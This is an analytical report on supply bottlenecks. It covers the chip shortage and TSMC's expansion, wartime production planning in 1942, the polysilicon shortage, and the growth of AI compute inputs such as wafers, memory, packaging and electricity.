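Tom's Hardware gives TSMC's spending for 2019 and 2021. The 2020 figure is the three-year total of $62 billion in the Taipei Times (2022) minus those two years' spending. TSMC (2024) reports its spending for 2022, converted here from Taiwanese dollars, and for 2023. The wafer count for 2021 comes from TSMC's report on 2022. The world figures come from the trade association SEMI. Equipment spending for 2020 and 2021 is from *Global Fab Equipment Spending Projected to Log Record High in 2022* (2022), the 2022 estimate and the first two capacity figures are from *Global Fab Equipment Spending Forecast to Reach All-Time High* (2022), and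 capacity growth in 2023 is from SEMI (2024).

TSMC invested about 1.75 times as much in 2021 as in 2020, but it shipped only about 8% more wafers in 2022. World capacity grew about 4% a year between 2010, when it passed 16 million wafers a month, and the end of 2020, when it was about 24 million. (SEMI converts all wafers to their 200 mm equivalents.) The rush to invest raised that growth to about 7% a year.

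Demand weakened before most of the new fabs opened. In October 2022, SEMI (2022) noted that some shortages had eased, while the announced fabs would increase output only in 2024 or 2025. Chipmakers started up 11 new volume fabs in 2023 and planned to start 42 in 2024. In 2021, TSMC broke ground on its first advanced fab in Arizona and planned a fab in Kumamoto, Japan, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to increase capital spending to $40 billion this year* (2022). Both reached volume production only in late 2024, as TSMC (2026) told investors.

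The new spending was also poorly matched to the shortage. TSMC planned to put 70–80% of its 2022 budget into its latest processes, but car makers were mostly short of chips made with older ones.

Some of the demand had been temporary. A buyer rebuilding its stock from 5 days' supply to 40 has to order an extra 35 days' worth of chips, about 10% of a year's use. Once the stock is full, the buyer's orders fall by that amount even if it uses as many chips as before. SEMI attributed the 2023 slowdown to weaker demand and to buyers running down their stocks.

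TSMC shipped 21% fewer wafers in 2023 than in 2022, and it cut its spending. In January 2022 it budgeted $40–44 billion for that year, and in June it said it would again budget more than $40 billion for 2023. It spent about $36 billion in 2022 and $30 billion in 2023. Its quarterly spending fell from $9.9 billion at the start of 2023 to $5.2 billion at the end.

TSMC shipped only 15.0 million wafers in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2022, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026). Its dollar revenue was about 60% higher than in 2022, partly because it sold more leading-edge wafers, which cost much more. Nodes of 7 nm and below brought in 53% of its wafer revenue in 2022 and 77% in the last quarter of 2025. A forecast based only on total wafers would have missed most of that change.

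### Extending a fab or building a new one

A new fab goes through much the same stages as a battery factory, but most of them take longer.

1. **Permits and design.** The company needs a large site with little vibration, reliable electricity and, by some estimates, around five million gallons of water a day.
2. **Building and clean room.** Contractors put up the shell and fit out the clean room, a hall with filtered air, because dust can ruin a chip. The shell accounts for 20–40% of the cost of a new fab, by VerWey's figures.
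3. **Machines.** Suppliers take around 12–18 months to deliver the latest equipment, Epoch AI estimates. One of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines arrives in 40 freight containers.
4. **Qualification and ramp.** Customers test the first chips, and the fab then raises its output and yield.

A fab is still far from ready when its building is finished. TSMC completed the building for its second Arizona fab before moving in the machines.

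Epoch AI puts the total lead time at about two years for a major upgrade of an existing fab and four to five years for a new leading-edge one, including permits. Wei's figures of two to three years to build a new fab and one to two years to ramp it up add up to three to five years. A foundry can increase output at one node sooner by converting machines from another, as TSMC is doing with some of its 5 nm equipment to make more 3 nm chips, but this redirects capacity away from 5 nm chips.

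A company could also build shells before it knew whether it would need them, then order machines once demand was clear. It would risk less than half the cost of a fab and might cut the later wait to about two years. In April 2026 an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would build extra clean rooms in advance, since space seemed to be short. Wei replied that TSMC was speeding up both clean room construction and machine purchases, but he did not commit to building ahead of demand.

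Construction times vary a good deal between countries. VerWey examined 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and measured the time from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 682 days. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654, while the Americas took 736 and Southeast Asia 781. The gap between the United States and East Asia has widened:

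| Country | New fabs, 1990–2000 | New fabs, 2010–20 | Average days to build, 2010–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 | 22 | 918 |
| China | 14 | 95 | 675 |
| Taiwan | 27 | 27 | 642 |

In the 1990s the American average had been 665 days. VerWey blames slow permitting for part of the difference, although his figures count from the start of construction and so leave out most of the wait for permits. They also exclude extensions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often prefer. Size also affects construction time. The largest fabs, those able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took an average of 731 days in Taiwan and 655 in China, but Taiwan had only four of them.

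An executive at Exyte, which builds fabs, described a larger gap in TrendForce (2025), saying that a fab takes twice as long and costs twice as much to build in the United States as in Taiwan. His example from Taiwan took about 19 months to construct, but his American figure also covered permits and design, so the two may not be fully comparable. TSMC's first Arizona fab took at least 1,000 days from groundbreaking to volume production, which is slow even by recent American standards.

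### Why foundries expand cautiously

A fab costs almost as much a year at half capacity as at full capacity. Suppose one costs $20 billion, which the company writes off over five years, and has other fixed costs of $1 billion a year. It can make 400,000 wafers a year, each selling for $18,000 and using $2,500 of materials. These numbers are invented but realistic in scale.

| Share of capacity used | Annual profit or loss |
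|---|---|
| 100% | $1.2 billion profit |
| 80% | about zero |
| 60% | $1.3 billion loss |

TSMC's accounts for 2023 show the same effect. The company shipped 21% fewer wafers, but its production costs rose 8% in Taiwanese dollars, so the average wafer cost 37% more to make. The start of 3 nm production explains some of the increase. TSMC warns in its annual report to American regulators (*Form 20-F*) that the industry has gone through long periods of overcapacity, and that lines shut in a downturn may not restart in time for the next upturn.

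TSMC is less exposed than the example suggests. It kept 42.6% of its revenue as operating profit even in 2023, so a half-empty fab would hurt its profits without threatening its survival. Makers of older chips usually have thinner margins, so they have more reason to fear a glut. TSMC also loses little by waiting to add capacity, because it has few rivals at the leading edge.

Wei nevertheless told investors in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that investing $52–56 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies and had checked that they could afford their orders. Such checks have limits, since TSMC's June 2022 plan to spend more than $40 billion in 2023 was also meant to meet customer demand and turned out to be at least 30% too high.

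### Deposits and long-term contracts

Customers can take on some of the risk. In a long-term contract, a customer promises to buy a certain number of wafers a year, often at an agreed price. A customer can also pay before the foundry builds, which helps pay for the machines and gives the customer something to lose if it withdraws. If customers of the hypothetical fab had committed to buying 300,000 wafers a year for five years, its worst annual loss would be about $0.35 billion.

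Foundries that make older chips, including GlobalFoundries and UMC, signed contracts of this kind during the shortage, some with advance payments. The Commerce Department also reported that Ford had formed a partnership with GlobalFoundries, and General Motors with seven chip producers. Ford's agreement was to explore ways to work together, which is much weaker than a promise to buy.

Car makers had a strong reason to pay for more capacity. Some analysts estimated that car makers lost more than $210 billion in revenue in 2021, over twice what all chipmakers spent on fab equipment that year. But a single car maker uses only a small part of a fab's output and often buys its chips through parts suppliers, so it would have had to pay for capacity that mostly served its competitors.

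A contract also depends on the customer honoring it. TSMC's ten largest customers provided 70% of its revenue in 2023, and the largest provided 25%. A foundry may agree to renegotiate with a customer that size rather than lose it. Even with a contract signed in 2021, a foundry could not have built a new leading-edge fab by 2022.

### The case record

| Entry | Chip manufacturing |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | Electronics sales from the spring of 2020, then recovering car sales. World capacity had grown about 1.04x a year from 2010 to 2020 |
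| Starting size | About 24 million wafers a month at the end of 2020, with over 90% of capacity in use |
| Average and peak multiple | World capacity, 1.07x a year from 2020 to 2023, with a best year of 1.08x. TSMC's capital expenditure, 1.35x a year from 2019 to 2022, with a best year of about 1.75x |
| Lead time | About two years for a major upgrade, three to five for a new fab |
| Slowest input | Fab capacity, above all for older chips |
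| End of growth | Demand weakened and buyers ran down their stocks |

The 7.4% growth in 2021 is the best evidence of a short-run limit, because fabs were full and customers were waiting. Later growth gives only a lower bound on how fast the industry could have grown, since companies slowed their expansion when demand fell.

### What carries over to AI chips

The lead times apply most directly to AI compute, because AI chips are made in the same kind of fab, usually by the same company, and foundries have to order lithography machines from the same supplier.

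The growth rate of 1.07x a year is a weaker guide to AI chips, because it covers every kind of chip. In June 2024 SEMI (2024) forecast that capacity at 5 nm and below would grow 13% that year and 17% in 2025, compared with 6% and 7% for the whole industry. Foundries prefer to invest in leading-edge capacity, which AI chips need, so these chips should not face the underinvestment that left car makers short.

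AI chips also need advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which had little to do with the shortage of 2020–2023. TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6x in 2024, far faster than any wafer capacity in this episode, so wafer growth rates are a poor guide to how fast packaging can grow.

AI buyers are in a better position than car makers were. They are few and rich, they can ask TSMC for capacity directly, and in 2025 they could still take many more advanced wafers from other buyers. Once those other buyers resist, AI buyers will have to wait for new fabs to get more wafers.

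## How to find the slowest input

Car makers that ran short of chips in 2021 could not make up for them with extra steel or labour. When a product's inputs can't replace one another, the most an industry can make is:

output = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply of the input / amount needed per unit)

The input with the lowest result is the slowest input.

### A worked example

Suppose a pump needs 10 kg of copper, one motor and three hours of testing by a skilled worker.

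| Input | Needed per pump | Supply a year | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 10 kg | 1,000 tonnes | 100,000 pumps |
| Motors | 1 | 130,000 | 130,000 pumps |
| Testing | 3 hours | 480,000 hours | 160,000 pumps |

The industry can make 100,000 pumps a year, and copper is the slowest of its three inputs. If the copper supply doubles, output rises by only 30%, to 130,000, because the motors run out. If the supply of motors then doubles too, output reaches only 160,000, 60% above the original level, because there are too few testers.

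The slowest-growing input may not be the one that limits output now. Suppose that, from the same starting point, copper supply grows 1.5x a year, motors 1.3x and testing 1.1x. The table shows how many pumps, in thousands, each supply could support.

| Year | Copper | Motors | Testing | Output | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 160 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 150 | 169 | 176 | 150 | 1.5x |
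| 2 | 225 | 220 | 194 | 194 | 1.3x |
| 3 | 338 | 286 | 213 | 213 | 1.1x |

Testing grows slowest throughout, but at the start there is enough of it for 60% more pumps. It limits output only when that slack is gone:

years until an input runs short = ln(output it is enough for / current output) / ln(growth multiple of output / growth multiple of the input)

For testing, this is ln 1.6 / ln(1.5/1.1), or about a year and a half. Motors never limit output in this version, although they were the next input to do so when supplies were fixed.

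A teaching calculator from Stanford skips this step and uses the lowest of four growth rates, 15% a year for electric power, as the growth rate of AI compute. That would be correct only if power were already the limiting input and chips still needed as much power per unit of compute. By comparison, installed AI compute tripled in 2025.

### Outbidding other buyers

An industry that uses only part of an input's supply can grow by redirection, taking the rest from other buyers. If its share is s, then:

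largest growth from redirection = 1/s

An industry that uses 5% of an input's supply can grow 20-fold by taking over the rest, while one that uses 50% can only double. After that, an industry can grow only as fast as that supply, unless it learns to use less of the input per unit of output. In the next table, the industry doubles every year for as long as it can, while the supply of the input grows 10% a year.

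| Year | Industry's use | Total supply | Share | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 5% | – |
| 1 | 10 | 110 | 9% | 2x |
| 2 | 20 | 121 | 17% | 2x |
| 3 | 40 | 133 | 30% | 2x |
| 4 | 80 | 146 | 55% | 2x |
| 5 | 160 | 161 | 99% | 2x |
| 6 | 177 | 177 | 100% | 1.1x |

The industry's share of the input's market is a better warning of a shortage than its output, which doubles steadily for five years with no sign of trouble. If new supply takes three years to build, suppliers have to start in year 2 to prevent the shortage, when the industry still accounts for only 17% of the market.

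In practice growth slows earlier, because some other buyers will pay almost any price to keep their supply. If they keep a share r of the total supply, the limit on growth through redirection is (1 − r)/s. With r at 40%, the industry in the table could grow 12-fold this way instead of 20-fold.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In 1942 American officials had to work out what limited the output of a whole economy. The War Production Board, a civilian agency, had a Planning Committee led by the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, who had developed the country's national income statistics, ran its research. *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (Civilian Production Administration, 1946) records how the committee's estimates compared with the military's plans for munitions and war construction.

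| Date | Planned for 1942 | Feasible in 1942 | Planned for 1943 | Feasible in 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1942 | $62.6 billion | $40 billion | $110 billion | $60 billion |
| September 1942 | about $55 billion | $45–47 billion | $97 billion, including work left over from 1942 | $75–80 billion |

The early estimates were based on national income, the labour force and raw materials. By September Kuznets was relying mainly on how fast production had recently grown, which made his estimate an outside view. In October Stacy May, the board's chief statistician, reported that copper would be 26% short of requirements and aluminium 14% short. May's item-by-item figures supported Kuznets's conclusion that the programme was about a quarter too large.

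Kuznets warned against reading too much into any one shortage. An apparent lack of materials could be a lack of finished components, caused by too few machines or poor organisation, and solving it might expose another limit. Nathan added that annual totals hid shortages, because a surplus late in the year could offset a gap that had stopped production for months.

Their main worry was that an impossible programme would reduce output. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history from 1946, describes how this happened. Every supply officer placed orders wherever he could, and each manufacturer then ordered materials and machines to expand, until everyone was waiting for something. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escort ships. Factories were ahead of schedule on easy items and behind on the hard ones needed to complete the same weapons.

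General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply service, urged the board to reject and suppress the findings, according to the Hoover Institution's book review *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*. The committee accepted that high goals spurred effort and helped to restrict civilian production. But it thought they would be harmless only if officials could keep all parts of the programme in balance, which they couldn't yet do.

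The board sided with the economists in October, and in November the military chiefs cut their 1943 programme from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion. Kuznets was pleased with the total but noticed that more than half of the cut had come from the army's supply programme, which was mainly equipment for ground troops. The goals that were hardest to meet had changed much less, and the goal for merchant ships had risen. The aircraft programme still required almost four times the 1942 output by weight, and manufacturers achieved 2.4 times. Cutting a budget by 14% does little to relieve a shortage of the slowest input if the cuts fall on things that don't use it.

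The economists' estimates were fairly accurate. *Full Tide of War* puts actual production in 1942 at roughly $44 billion, about 10% above the $40 billion they had thought feasible. The March plan was more than 40% higher than actual production.

Nathan's staff applied the same reasoning to soldiers. The army planned to have 7.8 million men by the end of 1943, but the available ships could carry and supply only about 2.5 million abroad. Including troops for training and home defence, the army could use 5.1 million. The other 2.7 million would be neither fighting nor making weapons.

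### The Controlled Materials Plan

Until then the government had mostly given each order a priority rating. A rating told a manufacturer which order to fill first, but nothing kept the total within the supply of metal, and officials gave top ratings to so many orders that the ratings lost their meaning. The Controlled Materials Plan, which the board announced in November 1942, started from the supply of steel, copper and aluminium. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how it worked:

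1. Each claimant agency, such as the army or navy, calculated how much of each metal its programme needed.
2. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. Contractors passed part of their allotments on to subcontractors. Each allotment had a number that served as a ration ticket at the metal mills.

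The calculation in step 1 relied on bills of materials, which list how much of each input goes into a product. These quantities are the "amount needed per unit" in the minimum rule. The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) gave instructions for these lists. Officials controlled only three metals because they expected that limiting them would also limit demand for other inputs. For example, an agency with less steel would also need fewer engines and workers.

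Landon-Lane and Rockoff give the figures for the last quarter of 1943:

| Metal | Requested | Expected supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper, excluding alloys (million lb) | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million lb) | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies requested 27% more steel than was available, yet they did not use all the steel they received. They had inflated their requests because they expected them to be cut. Buyers' requests during a shortage are therefore a poor measure of what they need, and unused ration tickets are a sign that the shortage is ending.

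Landon-Lane and Rockoff found from monthly figures that munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. They also tested for a general acceleration afterwards and found none. This timing is strong evidence against the view of many historians that the plan caused the huge rise in output between 1942 and 1943. Nathan himself had predicted in October 1942 that the plan would have little effect on 1943 production. The timing is weaker evidence against the view that the programme cuts of late 1942 raised output, because they came early enough to have helped.

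### The polysilicon shortage, 2004–2008

No government rationed polysilicon, the slowest input for solar panel makers. For decades they had relied largely on scrap silicon from chipmakers, according to Bernreuter Research's *Why China dominates the global polysilicon market*. The scrap ran short in 1996, but when chip sales fell in 1998 and again after 2000, polysilicon producers sold their spare output to the solar industry.

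A study for the European Commission predicted in 1999 a shortage around 2005, but nobody acted on it. The producers had just lost money by expanding for chipmakers and wanted firm commitments before they built again. Panel makers saw a low market price and did not want to pay years in advance.

Germany then raised its solar subsidies in 2004, and demand soared. The polysilicon spot price, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, rose from $24 a kilogram in 2003 to $400 in 2007, according to MIT Technology Review's *Solar Costs Heading Down* (2008). The exact peak in 2008 is uncertain. PV Tech's *Polysilicon pricing to begin ‘precipitous plunge’ in 2009, says iSuppli report* put it at up to $500, while The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008) gave a high of only $250. Most panel makers bought at contract prices instead of the spot price.

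The polysilicon shortage held solar's growth far below demand, according to Greentech Media's *Silicon Starvation*. Diverting polysilicon from chipmakers could no longer help much. Forecasters expected solar to account for more than half of polysilicon demand by 2008–09 (PV Tech, *Polysilicon shortages to end in 2008 reports Frost & Sullivan*), so even taking all of the chipmakers' share would not have doubled solar's supply.

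Some companies used less silicon per watt. Sun & Wind Energy (2006) reported that SunPower needed less than 8 grams per watt in 2006, while its competitors needed 10 to 11. SunPower could therefore make about 30% more panels from the same amount of silicon.

Only new plants could do much to ease the polysilicon shortage, and each could easily take three years to design, build and ramp up. Once prices soared, panel makers agreed to pay in advance, and producers expanded. The four largest producers expected to add 17,000 tonnes of capacity in 2008. At 10 grams per watt, that is enough for 1.7 GW of panels, compared with world output of 2.1 GW in 2006. New companies also entered the market, and the number of plants rose from 11 in 2004 to 61 in 2010.

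More than 40 plants closed between late 2010 and early 2013, even though panel output had grown more than 17-fold from 2006 to 2011. Companies had planned new plants while prices were high and could not stop construction without heavy losses. Bernreuter's *Why the pork cycle has returned to the polysilicon market* describes the same pattern after 2020, with another shortage followed by too much building in China, where a new plant can still take two years.

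### Four remedies and how long they take

| Remedy | Effect in the minimum rule | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect | More supply for one industry, less for others | Weeks or months if the input needs no conversion, up to two years if it does |
| Substitute | A different input takes its place | Months if the alternative already exists, two years or more if it is new |
| Redesign | Less of the input needed per unit | A year or more for the first gains, then gradual improvement |
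| Expand | More total supply | Usually two to five years for a complex factory |

Redirecting existing equipment is usually the quickest way to increase output. Drillers moved rigs from gas to oil without rebuilding them, but converting a car-engine factory to make aircraft engines took about 23 months.

A substitute may perform worse. In May 1942 American shipyards lacked turbines and gears for fast cargo ships, while production of simpler steam engines was ahead of schedule. In a report to Nathan's committee, the economist Mordecai Ezekiel suggested that some yards temporarily build slower ships that used steam engines. There were enough of these engines for about 75 extra ships that year, but a fast ship could move about as much freight as two slow ones. During the polysilicon shortage, companies began selling less purified silicon in 2006, two years after demand took off. Almost half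 of these companies had disappeared by the end of 2010.

Redesigning a product can eventually save a lot of a scarce input, but it is less useful in an emergency. Solar panels needed only a quarter as much polysilicon per gigawatt in 2023 as in 2006, with the amount falling about 8% a year. In December 1942, Fred Searls, a member of Nathan's committee, judged that redesigning aircraft to save scarce materials would come too late to make the 1943 target achievable.

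Expansion times depend on the technology. Polysilicon plants using the standard process took about four years to build, and those using a newer one about two and a half, according to PV Tech's *Is polysilicon heading for shortage?*

### A checklist for a new case

A forecaster can fill in this table for each important input, preferably with quarterly figures.

| Entry | Use | Polysilicon, 2004–2008 |
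|---|---|---|
| Amount needed per unit | Converts supply into possible output | 10–11 grams per watt for most makers in 2006 |
| Current supply | Shows which input is slowest now | The output of 11 plants in 2004 |
| Share already taken | Gives the limit on redirection, 1/s | Forecast to pass half in 2008–09 |
| Number of suppliers | Suggests how much competition pushes them to build | Few at first, then dozens |
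| Lead time to expand | Shows whether new supply can arrive before the slack runs out | About three years |
| Suppliers' willingness to expand | Shows when the lead time will start | Low until customers paid in advance |

A supplier's willingness to expand is the hardest entry to fill in, because it depends on who bears the risk. Critics accused Alcoa, the leading American aluminium producer, of expanding too slowly before 1941. When the government offered contracts with good profits and little risk, Alcoa built new plants, and production tripled between 1941 and 1943. Signed contracts, advance payments and construction under way are better evidence of willingness than a supplier's stated plans. Without them, a forecaster should allow for the time suppliers may spend waiting for a commitment, as well as the time they need to build.

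## The AI build-out measured the same way

Demand for AI chips jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and four years later buyers still couldn't get enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. Epoch AI describes this as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to quarterly sales, so the rate applies to sales rather than to total capacity.

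Growth has slowed over the period that average covers. Quarterly sales grew roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers, and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI saw some signs of further slowing, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chip, Rubin. By contrast, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips, measured in computing power, doubled from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

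Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running, because installation takes a quarter or two. The sales estimates are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. If they were off by the same factor every year, the growth rate would not be affected.

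### Separating more hardware from better hardware

In a 2024 study of how far AI could grow by 2030, Epoch AI compared the 4x annual growth in training compute with the peak annual growth of solar installations (1.5x) and mobile phone adoption (2x). This comparison makes the AI build-out look faster than it was, because much of the 4x came from better chips. Only the physical part of the growth is comparable to the ramp-ups in aircraft or solar panels.

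Electric power is a convenient measure of the physical part, since every extra watt needs generating capacity, cables and cooling:

growth in power = growth in compute / growth in performance per watt

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance per watt of leading AI systems improved 1.34x a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a 3.3x increase in compute means about a 2.5x increase in power. The table applies the same formula to other measures. Performance per watt is the paper's figure in the first two rows and compute divided by power in the others.

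| Measure | Compute | Performance per watt | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold per quarter, trend since 2022 | 3.3x | 1.34x | 2.5x |
| Chips sold per quarter, trend since 2024 | 2.5x | 1.34x | 1.9x |
| Chips sold in the first nine months of 2025, against the same months of 2024 | 2.8x | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| All chips sold up to September 2025, against a year earlier | 3.3x | 1.25x | 2.6x |
| Largest single data centre, since mid-2024 | 3.3x | 1.4x | 2.3x |

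The third and fourth rows are sums of Epoch AI's chip-by-chip estimates. The power figure in the last row comes from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which reports that the record power for a single site has doubled every ten months.

Uncertainty about compute growth affects the estimate of power growth more than uncertainty about efficiency does. Performance per watt could plausibly have improved by between 1.25x a year, from dividing Pilz and colleagues' performance trend by their power trend, and 1.4x a year, from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Over that range, compute growth of 3.3x a year implies power growth of 2.4x to 2.6x. The 90% interval for compute growth gives a wider range for power growth, from 2.0x to 3.1x.

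Counting chips would give a very different answer. Designers sold only about 1.3 times as many in the first nine months of 2025 as a year earlier, but the new chips were much larger. Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,200 watts and the H100 at 700. Most other physical measures agree better with power:

| Measure | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging capacity | end of 2024 to end of 2025 | 1.9x |
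| High-bandwidth memory sold, by value | 2024–25 | 1.9x |
| Four largest designers' spending on chip components | 2024–25 | 2.4x |
| Electricity used by AI servers | 2025–26, projected | about 2x |

The memory figure uses estimates of $18 billion and $35 billion from Micron, one of the three makers. Both the memory and component figures include price changes. The last row is calculated from two forecasts. Gartner (2026) expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, up from 447 TWh, with AI servers accounting for 31%. Tom's Hardware reports that AI servers' share was roughly 20% a year earlier, so their electricity use would rise from about 89 to 175 TWh.

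The physical build-out is therefore growing about 2x a year now, and grew about 2.5x a year including the 2023 surge. American wartime aircraft output grew 2.3x a year by weight. In peacetime, solar panel output grew 1.78x a year in its fastest five years, and the amount of American fibre laid grew 1.8x a year. Cloud companies' large sites grew about 1.3x a year in the 2010s. AI is expanding at close to the wartime rate and somewhat faster than any commercial case.

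Some of this growth came from memory redirected from Chinese customers to American designers. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers, and new American export controls then closed off most of that market. Epoch AI attributes the American designers' larger share of memory in 2025 partly to this. There is little sign that a lack of buyers slowed the growth, since the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in early 2026. The recent rate is therefore fairly good evidence of how much suppliers were able and willing to deliver.

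### Money spent and money projected

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle buy much of the world's AI hardware. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds up their capital expenditure and estimates the cost of the American data centres now planned.

| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Five companies, 2020 | about $97 billion | spent |
| Five companies, 2025 | over $400 billion | spent |
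| Five companies, 2026 | over $800 billion | projected |
| American AI build-out, 2025–32 | $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year | mostly projected |

Spending grew about 33% a year from 2020 to 2025, but growth has accelerated. Epoch AI puts recent growth at 70% a year. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects a 75% rise for 2026, while Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending will roughly double. Not all of this spending is on AI, and some of the increase comes from higher memory prices.

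The projected build-out would be larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecom booms, but it is far from certain. Measured investment was 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026. For the projection to hold, the average share over eight years would have to be about 2.6 times that. The measured and projected figures also differ in scope, because Epoch AI counts only computer purchases above the earlier trend. Columbia Business School reports another estimate by Van Nieuwerburgh, 2.8% of GDP.

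In 2026 the five companies' capital expenditure is set to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. They increasingly use leases, joint ventures and private lenders, which makes them depend on outside investors, as telecom companies did. They are far more profitable than those companies were, but repayment of the new data centres' debts still depends on a small number of tenants.

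Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a campus that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) at about $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Filled with Nvidia's GB300 racks, the campus would hold a little over a million H100-equivalents. He projects that 183 GW will be complete by 2032. With the same racks, that capacity would hold about 195 million H100-equivalents, or ten times what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

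Even this would be a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 needed about 30 GW to run at full power. (The earlier figure of 21 GW is based on the assumption that every chip was as efficient as Nvidia's 2025 models.) Epoch AI puts about 72% of the world's AI compute in the United States, which works out to roughly 22 GW. Adding 183 GW to that in seven years means growth of 1.35x to 1.4x a year. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.34x a year, American AI compute would grow about 1.8x a year, well below its recent rate. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is a projection from planned projects, and companies may announce more, so it is not a ceiling.

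### The state of each input

The room for redirection is again one divided by AI's share of the input.

| Input | AI's share | Room for redirection | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge wafers | 11–12% in 2025 | 8–9x in theory | TSMC's customers call them the biggest constraint |
| Advanced packaging | 80–85% in late 2025 | about 1.2x | Less scarce than in early 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | nearly all in late 2025 | almost none | Sold out, with shortages expected through 2027 |
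| Electricity, United States | a few per cent | about 30x in theory | Long queues for turbines and grid connections |
| Skilled labour | no good estimate | probably large | The biggest sites still open in under two years |
| Local permission | does not apply | none, but builders can go elsewhere | Voters increasingly hostile |

Packaging was the slowest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its packaging capacity within a year, and memory became the slowest input. Memory's share of an AI chip's component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to two-thirds at the end of 2025.

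Newer chips carry more memory, but slightly less per unit of compute. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the older H200, and counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. That works out to 114 gigabytes per H100-equivalent, compared with 141 for the H200. This change eases the memory shortage a little, but designers could not cut memory per unit of compute much further without making the chips worse at running models for users.

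Wafers were already scarce in April 2026, although total leading-edge capacity seems to have far more slack. If AI designers doubled their use of leading-edge wafers every year while total capacity grew 17% a year, the rate SEMI forecast for 2025, they would exhaust the world's supply in about four years, or in three if phone makers and other buyers kept 40% of it. One likely reason for the current scarcity is that chips such as Rubin are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, so AI designers are competing for that node's capacity rather than for all leading-edge capacity.

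Electricity is the opposite case, because AI uses only a few per cent of American power, according to Epoch AI. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* gives a figure of 6% for all data centres together. But households and factories will not give up much of their power. If AI's share is 3%, taking the entire supply would increase its power about 33x, but if everyone else keeps 90% of the total, the increase is only 3.3x. Existing data centre space would also be hard to convert, because many older halls would need extensive refits to power and cool AI racks.

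The turbine backlog is slowing new power supply. Grid connections may speed up, since federal regulators approved a reform on 18 June 2026 that aims to cut the wait from several years to about 90 days. But AEI, a Washington think tank, points out that the regulators cannot speed up permits for transmission lines or build power plants.

AI's share of skilled labour is hard to estimate, because the electricians and pipefitters who build data centres also work on factories, housing and power plants. Epoch AI found from satellite images and permits that the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so their builders evidently found enough workers. But there may not be enough workers to build many more such sites at once.

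Local permission for data centres has become harder to get. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against them in nearly every local ballot measure. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

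The votes are weaker evidence of a national limit than the score suggests. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised, and AI companies need relatively few willing communities. Epoch AI estimates that 86 sites hold 44% of the world's AI compute. Most sites due to open in 2027 already have their permits, so refusals would start to reduce new capacity in about 2028. But a company that lost a gigawatt site would then need to find another place with land, power and permission, and such places are scarcer than willing towns.

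### The case record

| Entry | AI compute |
|---|---|
| Demand shock | ChatGPT in late 2022, then GPT-4. The power needs of the leading AI systems doubled every year from 2019 to 2025 |
| Starting size | Nvidia sold about 770,000 AI chips in 2022, equal to fewer than 300,000 H100s |
| Average and peak multiple | Compute sold, 3.3x a year since 2022, with a best year of about 6x in 2023. In power, about 2.5x and just under 4x. World flows |
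| Lead time | About two years for a large data centre, three to five for a new fab, five or more for some power plants |
| Slowest input | Packaging until early 2025, then memory, joined by leading-edge wafers in 2026 |
| End of growth | Still growing, with suppliers sold out |

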